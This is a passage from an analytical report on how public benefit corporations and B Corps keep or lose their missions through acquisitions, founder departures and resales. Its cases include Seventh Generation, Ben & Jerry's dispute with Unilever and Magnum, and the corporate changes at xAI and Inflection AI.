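A merger agreement for a listed company normally lets the target's board accept a "superior proposal" from someone else before closing. A PBC's board will want to judge proposals by all three interests it must balance. Suppose Larkwell is listed and signs with the pool company at $100 million, and then a maker of well pumps offers $95 million and plans to keep selling rural kits. Larkwell can't switch if "superior" means better for stockholders, but perhaps can if it means better on balance. Buyers are likely to resist the broader wording because it makes a signed deal less certain.

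A similar argument arises over "intervening events", unexpected developments that let a board withdraw its support for a merger. The usual clause covers events that are material to the company. A PBC's board might want it to also cover an event such as a contamination scandal that makes rural test kits far more valuable to the public but no more profitable. Ropes & Gray noted that no Delaware court had decided whether the balancing requirement still applies after a board signs a merger agreement. The MPower case concerned a financing, so the question appears to remain open.

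Ropes & Gray also expects each side to investigate the other's purpose. The buyer should read the PBC's past benefit statements. If the buyer is paying with its own shares, the PBC's board should consider whether the buyer would be a suitable steward of the public benefit. The company's minutes should record this reasoning, and a listed company's filings will describe it in detail.

None of these terms obliges the buyer to do anything for the mission after closing. A promise covering that period must be enforceable by someone the buyer doesn't control. If the pool company makes the promise to Larkwell, it will soon own the company entitled to sue. If it makes the promise to Larkwell's founders, they can sue, though they may have no financial loss to claim. So the contract should say that a court can order the buyer to keep the promise.

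In a company with thousands of stockholders, nobody may be able to take the founders' role. Merger agreements also commonly state that employees, customers and other outsiders gain no rights under them. The parties can make an exception, as Alexander and his co-authors recommended for the animal shelters in their pet food example, but a buyer has good reason to refuse.

No law sets how long a buyer's promises about a company's mission last. The directors of Ben & Jerry's negotiated lasting terms when they sold the company to Unilever in 2000. Many buyers instead announce their intentions in a press release, which the sellers usually can't enforce.

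### What happened to the companies

The table compares six acquired businesses. "Unconfirmed" means the company may still have the status, but this can be checked only in its current charter or B Lab's register.

| Business | Status before the sale | Buyer | Legal form since | Certificate since | The work since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plum Organics | Certified B Corp | Campbell Soup, 2013; Sun-Maid, 2021 | PBC under Campbell; now unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Stayed a separate business with food donations in 2015 |
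| Seventh Generation | Certified B Corp | Unilever, 2016 | Unconfirmed | Still certified in its report on 2024; renewal due in 2025 | Continued, with some targets missed |
| Method | PBC by 2016 | S.C. Johnson, 2017 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Still sells soaps and cleaners |
| Welly | Unconfirmed | Unilever; Forward Consumer Partners, deal announced October 2026 | PBC when Unilever announced the sale | Unconfirmed | Grew from bandages to a full first aid range |
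| JoJo Maman Bébé | Certified B Corp since 2016 | Next, 2022 | British company; the UK has no such form | B Lab's UK branch cites it as a success | Continued, according to B Lab |
| Allbirds' shoe business | PBC | American Exchange Group, 2026 | Clause did not transfer | Unconfirmed | New owner sells the shoes |

Plum is the clearest case of a company that kept both its legal form and its charitable work after being acquired. Campbell let it keep its management and run as a standalone business. Tagliente reports that Plum was still donating smoothies made for children who often miss meals, but he was writing only two years after the purchase. Campbell also had good commercial reasons to leave Plum alone, since Plum's sales had risen from $800,000 in 2008 to $93 million in 2012, according to Sustainable Brands.

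The clause did not prevent complaints about Plum's food. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Plum Organics Settlement Agreement* records that "Plum, PBC" and Campbell agreed with the consumer group on changes concerning Plum's pouches and snack bars. The group was not a stockholder, so it could not have used the PBC statute to force those changes.

AND1, a basketball clothing company, gave 5% of its profits to local charities and had a code of conduct for its overseas suppliers. Brown's *Acquisitions*, an article from B Lab's UK branch, recounts that the founders sold the company in 2005 and saw those practices quickly disappear. Two of them then helped found B Lab. AND1 had no public benefit clause for the sale to test, because the first benefit corporation law was still five years away.

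The sale of Seventh Generation, which makes plant-based cleaning products, is better documented. In April 2016 its chief executive, John Replogle, told Fortune (2016) that private ownership helped the company make better long-term decisions. Unilever approached him that spring, and by September he had agreed to sell. Replogle said he changed his mind because the two companies shared a sense of purpose.

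Seventh Generation's *2024 Impact* (2025) reports mixed progress eight years later. More than 96% of its products and packaging met its standard of being reusable, recyclable or biodegradable, up from 94% a year earlier. But its use of new plastic made from petroleum rose 4%, although it had promised to cut most of it by 2030. Its greenhouse gas emissions, excluding those from customers' use of the products, did not fall. The company also led business coalitions in Vermont and New York that supported laws to make large polluters pay the costs of climate change.

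The work seems to have survived the acquisition in substance, since a parent that only wanted to look green would have been unlikely to welcome that last campaign. The evidence comes from the company's own report, but a company writing purely to advertise itself would probably have left out the plastic.

Jeffrey Hollender, who co-founded Seventh Generation, gives a less favorable account in One Stop ESG's *We Spent Thirty Years Trying to Win a Game*. He says that Unilever never asked the company to compromise its values, but that ownership by a listed group ended its willingness to take risks and took away "the radical edge that made us matter". A sale can leave all the measurable work in place and still stop a company from trying anything that might embarrass its parent, a change that would not be easy to detect from a charter or an audit.

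Hollender had also been unable to protect his plans while the company was independent. Its board forced him out in 2010, six years before the sale. He now regrets not writing the company's values into its governing documents so that investors couldn't change them. Unilever later invited him to join Seventh Generation's Social Mission Board, but an invitation from the owner doesn't give a founder an enforceable right.

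### B Lab's rules after a sale

A subsidiary can hold a B Corp certificate even if its parent does not. B Lab's *Certifying Companies with Complex Structures* requires an acquired B Corp to report the change within 90 days and submit a new assessment within a year of the sale. Brown adds that some large companies get two years, and that a company needn't recertify early if its buyer is already a B Corp.

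To keep its own certificate, an acquired company must be "complete and distinct" from its parent. It needs its own executives and accounts, and those executives must control at least 90% of the product or service it delivers. It must also be able to see and improve conditions in at least 80% of its supply chain.

B Lab has added checks on wholly owned subsidiaries to make up for their lack of outside stockholders. Under the older three-year certificates, B Lab could require such a subsidiary to pay for a site review every term, whereas other companies had a 20% chance of one. The subsidiary also had to publish its full assessment and name its owner. This gave the public some of the information that a wholly owned Delaware PBC must give only to its parent.

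The newer rules require subsidiaries to be more independent. B Lab's *What to know about scoping your company for certification*, revised in October 2026, requires a subsidiary to be able to change its policies to meet the standards without its parent's approval. B Lab also no longer lets subsidiaries rely on the parent's board to oversee their social and environmental work. B Lab's *What to do if you experience a scope change* tells companies to report a change in control before it happens or immediately afterwards, where they previously had 90 days. The auditor may then bring the next audit forward or carry out a special one, which can be as light as a desk review.

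These rules can establish how much freedom a subsidiary has at the time of an audit, but they can't make the parent preserve it. The pool company could let Larkwell's executives set their own policies, wait for the certificate, and dismiss them a year later. B Lab could then withdraw the certificate, but that would matter to the pool company only if customers cared about the logo.

Brown accepts that some acquired B Corps cannot or will not keep their certification, but does not estimate how many do. The UK branch's list of successes includes companies that certified before acquisition and companies that certified after it. JoJo Maman Bébé was a B Corp before Next bought it, but the drinks company Innocent became one in 2018, five years after Coca-Cola acquired it. Innocent is evidence that a multinational will allow a subsidiary to become a B Corp, but not that an earlier commitment can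 survive a sale.

### Dr. Bronner's and the value of the logo

If customers stop trusting the B Corp logo, acquirers will have less reason to keep it. Dr. Bronner's, a family-run soap company, thinks B Lab has damaged that trust by certifying parts of large multinationals. The company became a B Corp in 2015 and describes itself as the highest-scoring one.

Dr. Bronner's objected in particular to three certifications, those of Unilever's Australian business and the coffee brand Nespresso in 2022 and Nestlé Health Science in 2023. In each case a subsidiary could use the logo while its parent remained uncertified. BBC's *The global environmental award hit by accusations of greenwashing* reports that Nespresso was accused in 2020 of having some Guatemalan suppliers that employed young children. Nespresso said at the time that it had zero tolerance of child labor and would act immediately.

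The soap company complained mainly about supply chains. It argued that most of the harm a food or cosmetics multinational does happens on the farms and in the mills that supply it, and hardly any in the offices of a national subsidiary. It wanted B Lab to require companies, especially multinationals, to get credible outside certification for all their major supply chains. Some B Corps, such as the clothing company Patagonia, already did this voluntarily.

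Dr. Bronner's and other B Corps published an open letter in June 2022. In January 2023, Dr. Bronner's privately warned B Lab that it would probably leave if the standards had not changed by 2024, according to Progressive Grocer's *Dr. Bronner’s Soap Brand to Dump B Corp Certification*. On February 11, 2025, the company announced that it would not recertify. It began taking the logo off its packaging, and the period covered by its last annual fee ended that September.

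B Lab replied that it was already strengthening its standards and promised "clear, impactful requirements that companies must meet" (CosmeticsDesign-Europe, *Dr. Bronner's drops B Corp certification after calling for reform*, 2025). The new standards, which set a separate minimum for each topic, appeared two months after the announcement. B Lab also tells the largest companies and their subsidiaries to adopt a formal human rights policy, publish tax figures country by country and disclose political contributions. These changes address part of the criticism but don't include the outside certification of every major supply chain that Dr. Bronner's had asked for.

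The case for certifying multinationals is that they are too large to leave out. One writer in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argued that the movement must get them on board, while accepting that consumers have good reason to be wary. A certified subsidiary may also influence its parent. Seventh Generation reports that it persuaded Unilever to examine the emissions financed by six of its main banks, after which Unilever began to question those banks about their practices. That is a modest result, and Seventh Generation might have achieved it without certification.

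Both sides could be right about different companies. If an acquired company had a mission before the sale, certification gives its new owner a reason to preserve that mission. A regional division of a multinational has no earlier mission to preserve, so certifying it doesn't help in this way and may reduce the value of the logo that acquired companies depend on.

### When the company is sold again

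Campbell supported Plum until 2021, when it sold the brand to Sun-Maid, the raisin company, to concentrate on soup, sauces and drinks. Campbell Soup Company's *Beloved baby food brand to join growing portfolio* quotes Sun-Maid's chief executive, who promised to carry on Plum's mission of serving babies "the very best food from the first bite". Almost any baby food company could make that promise, and it leaves out the hungry children for whom Plum had made its smoothies. Sun-Maid would have taken on the public benefit clause if it bought Plum's shares, but not if it bought only the brand and recipes.

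Welly is now going through the same process. Eric Ryan, who founded Method, created this first aid brand in 2016, and Unilever later owned it. PE Hub's *Forward Consumer Partners strikes deal to carve out Welly from Unilever* (2026) reports that Unilever agreed in October 2026 to sell it to Forward Consumer Partners. BFM Bourse's *Unilever cède Welly au fonds Forward Consumer Partners* gives the company's name as Welly Health PBC, so it was apparently still a benefit corporation at the end of Unilever's ownership. The new owner is an investment fund, and such funds usually buy companies to resell them, so Welly will probably be sold again.

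A change of leadership at the parent can have a similar effect to a second sale. When Unilever bought Seventh Generation, Fortune linked the deal to Unilever chief executive Paul Polman's emphasis on social impact. Polman left years ago, and his successors made no promises to the sellers.

Written promises can also fail in a second sale. Suppose the pump maker buys Larkwell, promises the founders in writing to sell rural kits for ten years, and sells Larkwell to the pool company after three. The pool company never signed that contract. The founders could sue the pump maker, but it no longer owns the factory, so at best they would probably win money.

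A better contract would forbid resale unless the next buyer signs the same promise. The founders could also have Larkwell itself make the promise, because a company's contracts remain in force when its shares change hands. Even then, the pool company could buy the factory and the brand instead of the shares, leaving Larkwell with a promise it could no longer carry out.

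## Ben & Jerry's: a mission protected by contract

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it promised in the merger agreement to preserve the company's social mission. No other promise of this kind has been tested for so long after a sale. Ben & Jerry's could not have had a benefit corporation charter at the time, because no state had a benefit corporation law until 2010. It became a certified B Corp only in 2012.

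Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and first sold shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 the shares had lost nearly half their peak value. Cohen and a group of investors offered $38 a share to take the company private, but Unilever offered $43.60, according to *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025), a note in a New York University law journal. The total price was $326 million, according to Legal Newsline. The directors insisted that any buyer acknowledge the social mission and accept an independent board to oversee it.

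### What Unilever agreed to

The terms, described in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), gave Ben & Jerry's a board of 11. Unilever filled two seats, one of them with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors. Unilever, as the only stockholder, had to elect the people they chose, and could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked.

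The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if it reasonably judged that the step would damage the brand's integrity. Unilever had primary responsibility for finance, operations and anything else the agreement didn't give to the board. It also chose the chief executive, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith, and the rest of the staff answered to the chief executive. The independent directors therefore had no employees of their own, and they didn't control the company's website.

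Many decisions fell on both sides of this line. Leaving a market for moral reasons, for example, affects the mission, the brand and operations. Van den Hoek notes that the agreement gave no guidance on how to resolve such conflicts.

Unilever gave the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a grant-making charity, $5 million and agreed that the company would donate at least $1.1 million a year for ten years, with the board deciding how to divide the money. The donations continued after the ten years, and by 2025 the foundation was receiving about $5 million a year.

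The agreement let Ben & Jerry's seek a court order against a breach, but Unilever now owned Ben & Jerry's. The independent board was not a party to the agreement, which did not expressly allow the directors to sue in the company's name.

Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, thought the arrangement would last. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said, as quoted in the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that the Ben & Jerry's Foundation filed jointly with the former directors.

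A public benefit clause would have protected the company less than its agreement with Unilever did, because a sole owner can delete such a clause. Under the agreement, Unilever accepted a board whose members were mostly chosen by others.

### The dispute over sales in occupied territory

For about 20 years the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private, though the directors at times considered suing. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, it objected that the closure would violate the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. Ben & Jerry's also campaigned for same-sex marriage and against some of President Trump's first-term policies.

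In July 2020 the board resolved to end sales in Israeli settlements in occupied Palestinian territory. Unilever resisted for a year. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. Fried and Reiter argue that the company could leave the settlements only by leaving Israel altogether, since Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers because of where they live. But the announcement promised that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it.

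At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever holdings. Zinger, whose license the board had tried to end, sued both Unilever and Ben & Jerry's. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving Zinger ownership of the local business, with permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the occupied territories under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name.

The board voted 5 to 2 to sue. A federal judge refused to block the transfer because the harm the board described was too speculative. The two sides settled that December, so no court decided whether Unilever had needed the board's consent. In a separate suit by Unilever's investors, another judge found that Unilever didn't have to disclose the 2020 resolution because the company kept operational control over whether to carry it out, according to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s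 Israel boycott*.

In the settlement, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million, in two installments, to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Unilever could refuse a group on reasonable grounds. In 2023 Unilever also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or on direct help for the farmers who grow them.

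### The second lawsuit and the chief executive

These promises soon led to new disputes. Unilever rejected the first two groups that Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. The board sued again that November, objecting among other things that Unilever had blocked donations to Jewish Voice for Peace and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, as Fortune (2024) reported.

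The board also accused Unilever of censorship. According to the brief, the board and Ben & Jerry's managers proposed a statement in December 2023 calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, and Unilever threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if they published it. Two months later Unilever's chief executive, Hein Schumacher, told Bloomberg that Unilever took no position on the war but that the Ben & Jerry's board "sometimes" gave its views. In January 2025 Unilever allegedly blocked a post about the minimum wage, health care, abortion and climate change because it mentioned Donald Trump.

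Unilever denies censoring the company. It argued in court that Ben & Jerry's advocacy had shifted to "one-sided, highly controversial, and polarizing topics" that put both companies and their employees at risk. No trial has tested either account.

In March 2025 Unilever told the board it intended to replace the chief executive, Dave Stever, who had joined Ben & Jerry's in 1988 as a factory tour guide. The brief quotes a performance review that criticized Stever for "repeatedly" giving in to the board's demands. The directors say Unilever announced its decision before the board had formed the committee that Unilever was supposed to consult, and gave them four days to respond. Unilever says it tried to consult them and that Stever resigned voluntarily.

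If the directors' account is accurate, Stever's removal shows how much the power to appoint the chief executive mattered. Unilever could dismiss the chief executive, who carried out the independent directors' decisions, even though it couldn't dismiss the directors themselves.

Unilever also pressured the foundation. In April 2025 it demanded the first audit in 24 years and threatened to stop the foundation's funding. It cut off the money in June, saying the trustees had resisted basic oversight. The foundation says the audit found no wrongdoing and that Unilever has refused to share the auditor's report.

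### Greenfield's resignation and the spin-off

Jerry Greenfield, one of the two founders the company is named after, resigned in September 2025 after 47 years. In an open letter that Cohen posted online, Greenfield wrote that the independence Unilever had promised was gone and that the company had been silenced for fear of upsetting people in power. He was an employee without a seat on the board, so his resignation changed nobody's legal rights.

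Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would separate its ice cream brands into a new company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The split took effect on December 6, 2025, and Unilever kept just under 20% of the shares. Magnum had told investors that the split would not change Ben & Jerry's governance.

Within ten days Magnum had amended the bylaws. A new nine-year limit, which counted past service, made Mittal and two other independent directors ineligible. The rest had to sign Magnum's code of conduct, which the former directors say would have let Magnum inspect personal phones they used for company business. They resigned instead, and by late January 2026 only the two directors appointed by the owner were left. Magnum also blocked the appointment of Chris Miller, the company's former head of social mission, a few days after its chief executive had called the appointment "excellent news".

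Magnum says the new rules are "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", in a statement quoted in VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*. The former directors reply that the agreement contains no term limit and that disqualifying a director is another way of removing one.

### The court's ruling and the new board

The foundation won permission to join the lawsuit in March 2026 (Reuters, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, 2026). On August 21, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth.

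Castel held that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf. The former directors had argued that the board's authority would be worthless without that power, since only Unilever, or a chief executive it appointed, could then take Unilever to court. Castel acknowledged a tension between the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue. But the agreement listed all the board's powers, and suing in the company's name was not among them, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026).

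The directors can still sue in their own right over missed payments under the settlement and can challenge the new eligibility rules. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant, as Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports.

| Promise | What happened | After the August 2026 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors choose their successors, and the owner can't remove them alone | Kept until December 2025, when Magnum's new rules led to the departure of all of them | Former directors can challenge the new eligibility rules |
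| The board has primary responsibility for the mission and brand | Unilever sold the Israeli business and allegedly blocked statements | Claims dismissed |
| The owner consults the board before replacing the chief executive | Unilever allegedly decided first and consulted afterwards | Claim dismissed |
| The company funds the foundation | Unilever stopped payments in 2025 | Claim dismissed |
| Unilever makes the payments in the 2022 settlement, as amended | Allegedly missed $2.5 million for human rights groups and $2 million for almond farmers | Claims can proceed |

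Ten days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors with experience in fields such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). Magnum had reportedly planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would then choose the other directors. The new directors may care a great deal about the mission, but under that plan the board no longer chooses its members independently of the owner.

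The foundation warned in July that its operations were at risk unless it got its funding back, though Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Cohen and Magnum also disagree about whether the mission survives in practice. In June, Cohen accused Magnum of destroying the brand's future by stopping it from criticizing Trump, while Magnum called the company a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*).

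Mittal has separately sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation. In September Magnum accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Press reports through September mention no trial or settlement of the remaining claims against Magnum.

### Did the board defeat its own purpose?

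Fried and Reiter call the independent directors "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a mission but answer to nobody. They think these guardians caused "double trouble" by harming Unilever's investors and getting the opposite of what they themselves wanted. Fried and Reiter use the case to warn about similar arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried discloses having given expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes.

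The board's campaign did backfire in Israel. Before it began, Zinger needed the company's consent to renew a license, but afterwards Zinger could sell the ice cream there indefinitely. The board won promises of money for human rights groups and Palestinian farmers, but that had not been its goal.

However, one failed campaign is a narrow basis for judging an arrangement that lasted 25 years. Fried and Reiter themselves report that it worked without open conflict for two decades, and in that time the board apparently saved a factory. Unilever's response also contributed to the failure in Israel, and no court decided whether that response was lawful.

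Fried and Reiter also argue that the board exceeded its mandate, because the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability and philanthropy and had to be nonpartisan. They point out that in the 2000 deal Ben & Jerry's agreed to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel. But the mission statement they quote includes eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities". According to the brief, a license agreement also required the board's consent before the company launched products in countries judged to be committing serious human rights abuses. Reasonable directors could have read their mandate either way, so the drafting is as much at fault as the directors.

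The evidence that the board harmed investors is mixed. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the 2021 announcement, but Unilever had just published disappointing results, and the headline of the news report that Fried and Reiter cite blames rising commodity prices. They also mention the departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, but the report they cite for it links his departure to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. When pension funds sell shares, other investors buy them, so the divestments took no money directly from Unilever.

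We also don't know how much the dispute contributed to the spin-off. Fried and Reiter suggest that Unilever wanted to protect itself from the board, but van den Hoek notes that Unilever's profit margin on ice cream was less than half its margin in other categories, such as personal care.

Unilever suffered boycotts, investigations and years of litigation over a brand it had bought for $326 million. Even if the larger estimates of harm are wrong, a buyer who knows this history will probably either refuse to accept a similar board or offer less for the company.

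### How resilient was control of the board?

Van den Hoek concludes instead that formal control, meaning the independent directors' majority on the board, proved "surprisingly resilient" and protected the mission far better than the agreement's other promises. Van den Hoek still considers the sale the decision that determined the company's fate, and urges founders to keep control.

The events up to the note's publication in 2025 support this ranking. Unilever sold the Israeli business, rejected donations and replaced the chief executive. But the independent directors kept their seats throughout, so they could keep objecting, negotiate a settlement and bring a second lawsuit. A promise to consult or to act in good faith helped them much less, because Unilever could say it had complied.

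Magnum then emptied those seats in less than two months. The earlier resilience may have depended on both the wording of the contract and Unilever's reluctance to attack the board openly. Fried and Reiter suggest that Magnum could act more freely because it is less prominent than Unilever and attracts less news coverage.

The August ruling further complicates the ranking. The challenge to the eligibility rules survived, which fits van den Hoek's view that control of the board was the stronger protection. But the claims over the settlement payments, which are ordinary contractual promises, also survived. Those promises specify an amount and a recipient, and the directors had signed the settlement themselves. The claims based on vaguer promises about the mission failed because the directors had no right to enforce those promises on the company's behalf.

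The outcome of the eligibility claim will show whether an owner that has promised not to remove directors can get around the promise by changing who qualifies. If the former directors lose, an owner with power over the bylaws can replace an independent board whenever it is willing to accept the bad publicity.

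## When founders leave or change their minds

Jerry Greenfield had neither votes nor a board seat when he resigned from Ben & Jerry's, but founders of younger companies often have both. When they leave, the company's loss depends on how much it relied on their votes, their influence over the board and their determination to pursue the mission.

### What a founder supplies

Votes come with shares, so a founder who resigns as chief executive can usually keep the shares already earned and go on voting against removal of the public benefit clause. The clause is in more danger when the founder sells those shares, or dies and leaves them to heirs with other plans. Suppose two founders each hold 20% of Larkwell, the hypothetical maker of well-water test kits, and the charter requires a two-thirds vote to delete the clause. Together they can block the change. If one retires and sells to the swimming-pool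 company, the other needs allies with a little over 13% of the votes to block it.

A supermajority provision or a special class of shares can replace much of this voting power, but only if the remaining holders want to use it.

A founder's influence over the board is harder to write into a charter. A charter can reserve seats for one class of stock, but founders often have influence because they chose the other directors or know the business better than anyone else on the board. Founders can lose that influence quickly, as Jeffrey Hollender did when Seventh Generation's board forced him out of the company he had co-founded.

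A charter can't make the people running a company want to pursue its mission. Someone at Larkwell decides each month whether the sales staff visit rural counties or pool shops. The stockholders never vote on that, and the directors may never hear of it. Even when a question does reach the board, the directors decide how to weigh the competing interests, as an article on OpenAI from Tufts University's Fletcher School points out.

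### xAI: the founder stayed

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and was still in charge when it gave up its benefit corporation status. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's business portal, shows that X.AI Corp. filed ordinary for-profit articles on March 9, 2023, though press accounts often say the company began as a benefit corporation. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), part of the nonprofit's safety ratings of AI companies, dates the switch to benefit corporation status to April 2023. The printout is dated April 14 and lists no amendment, so if the institute is right, the switch must have come later that month. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* instead cites a filing from late November.

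The amended charter committed xAI to "a material positive impact on society and the environment". This is the standard wording for a general public benefit, and it doesn't mention AI. Nevada law also required xAI to have an outsider assess its performance each year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

By May 9, 2024, Nevada records showed that xAI was no longer a benefit corporation, but hardly anyone noticed. That November, xAI described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation when it joined Musk's suit against OpenAI, which accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, still called it "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk", and Fortune (2025) listed it as one alongside Anthropic. CNBC broke the news of the change in August 2025. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit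 Corp' In Nevada*, which summarizes CNBC's report, even Toberoff seemed not to have known.

xAI has given no public reason for the change. CNBC noted that about a month later the company began running dozens of natural gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis, without the pollution controls that it and its supplier had promised. The timing is suggestive, but benefit corporation status would have been a weak obstacle to the turbines, because the people breathing the exhaust would probably have had no right to sue under it.

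xAI may also have dropped its benefit corporation status to avoid the reporting duty. CNBC found that it had never delivered an annual benefit report. It had been a benefit corporation for at most a little over a year, so it can't have missed many reports, but dropping the status ended the obligation to produce them.

Investors might also have asked for the change, since xAI announced a $6 billion funding round later in May 2024. No published evidence shows that they did, and xAI had already disclosed plans to raise at least $1 billion while it was a benefit corporation.

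At the OpenAI trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether it was a safety risk for an AI company to operate for profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk replied that it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk too. He said he objected to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit company, not to for-profit AI companies as such. In the reported testimony, he didn't explain why xAI had given up benefit corporation status, which is meant to temper the profit motive. The jury rejected his suit the following month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

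Founders sometimes abandon a mission themselves, though most advice on protecting one assumes that they want to keep it and that investors or buyers may not. There is no public sign that anyone forced Musk to drop xAI's benefit corporation status. Rules that rely on a founder's consent don't protect the mission when the founder changes their mind, and few people outside a private company will check its state filings to see whether that has happened.

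xAI merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. By the time of the merger it had no benefit corporation status left to negotiate over.

### Inflection AI: the founders left

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI in 2022. The company built its own language models and a free chatbot, Pi, meant to be a supportive companion. In *An Inflection point* (Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan, 2023), the founders explained that they had made the company a PBC because the moment called for a "responsible, safety-first approach". Its stated benefit was to develop AI products that "improve human well-being and productivity" while respecting individual freedoms and working for the common good. They called the PBC form "a modest step in the right direction".

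On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft's AI division, Microsoft AI. This was a hiring-and-licensing deal, in which a buyer hires a company's key people and licenses its technology without buying the company.

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes four agreements that accompanied the job offers:

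- a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property;
- a waiver in which Inflection and its stockholders gave up any claims against Microsoft over the hiring;
- a larger line of credit for Inflection, with fewer restrictions on its use;
- temporary technical support for Inflection from the employees who had moved.

Microsoft paid about $620 million for the license and $30 million for the waiver, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. Hu and Varghese, citing an unnamed source, reported that Inflection used the license fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors 1.5 times what they had invested (*Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*). Fast Company Middle East reported that the whole deal probably cost more than $1 billion, including pay for the people Microsoft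 hired.

An investor who put in $10 million would thus have received $15 million. That is a modest return for a venture fund, but the investors got cash from a company that had struggled to keep its users.

### Why a charter can't keep the staff

A PBC's charter doesn't make it harder for employees to resign, and California, where Inflection was based, enforces almost no agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

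The deal also involved none of the events that normally require a stockholder vote. Inflection didn't merge with anyone, and it probably didn't sell substantially all its assets, because it still owned everything it had licensed to Microsoft. A supermajority provision covering mergers and asset sales would probably not have applied. A founder could require a vote on licenses of the company's main technology, but Inflection's investors would have had strong reason to approve this one, because the fee repaid them.

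Inflection's board still had to decide whether to grant Microsoft the license, and as directors of a PBC, its members had to weigh the public benefit. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted the license so that its new employees could use their know-how without the risk of a lawsuit. Inflection could have refused and threatened to sue, but that wouldn't have brought the team back, and it might have left the company with a lawsuit and without the $650 million.

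The safe harbor might not have covered Hoffman, because he sat on the boards of both Microsoft and Inflection and so might not have counted as disinterested.

### The regulator's view of the deal

Microsoft argued that it had not acquired a business. Employees had taken up its offers individually, the deal didn't depend on how many accepted, and Inflection kept its products and the freedom to license them to others.

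The CMA disagreed. UK merger law defines an enterprise by its activities, regardless of which legal entity carries them out, and the regulator thought the development team was the core of any company building AI models or chatbots. Technology in this field goes out of date quickly without people who can keep improving it. Nearly the whole team had moved to Microsoft together, with its know-how and a license to its old work, so it could continue Inflection's consumer projects there. In September 2024 the CMA ruled that the deal counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

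The ruling concerned competition, but its reasoning also explains how a PBC can lose its mission even though the public benefit clause stays in its charter. A charter applies to a legal entity, and here the work moved to a different one. Suleyman's team went on building consumer AI at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation. Inflection kept its clause and its models, but the models would soon be obsolete unless it could hire a new team to develop them.

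The founders' departure may not have been the main cause of Pi's decline. The CMA found that Inflection had not managed to increase or sustain its user numbers and would have faced significant challenges winning customers from its rivals. If the founders had stayed, they might have had to cut Pi back themselves.

### Inflection under a new chief executive

Sean White replaced Suleyman at Inflection and hired new leaders. In August 2024 the company said it would limit how many messages Pi's free users could send and let them export their conversations. It turned toward business customers, such as a wealth management firm that needed its data to stay within the AI system.

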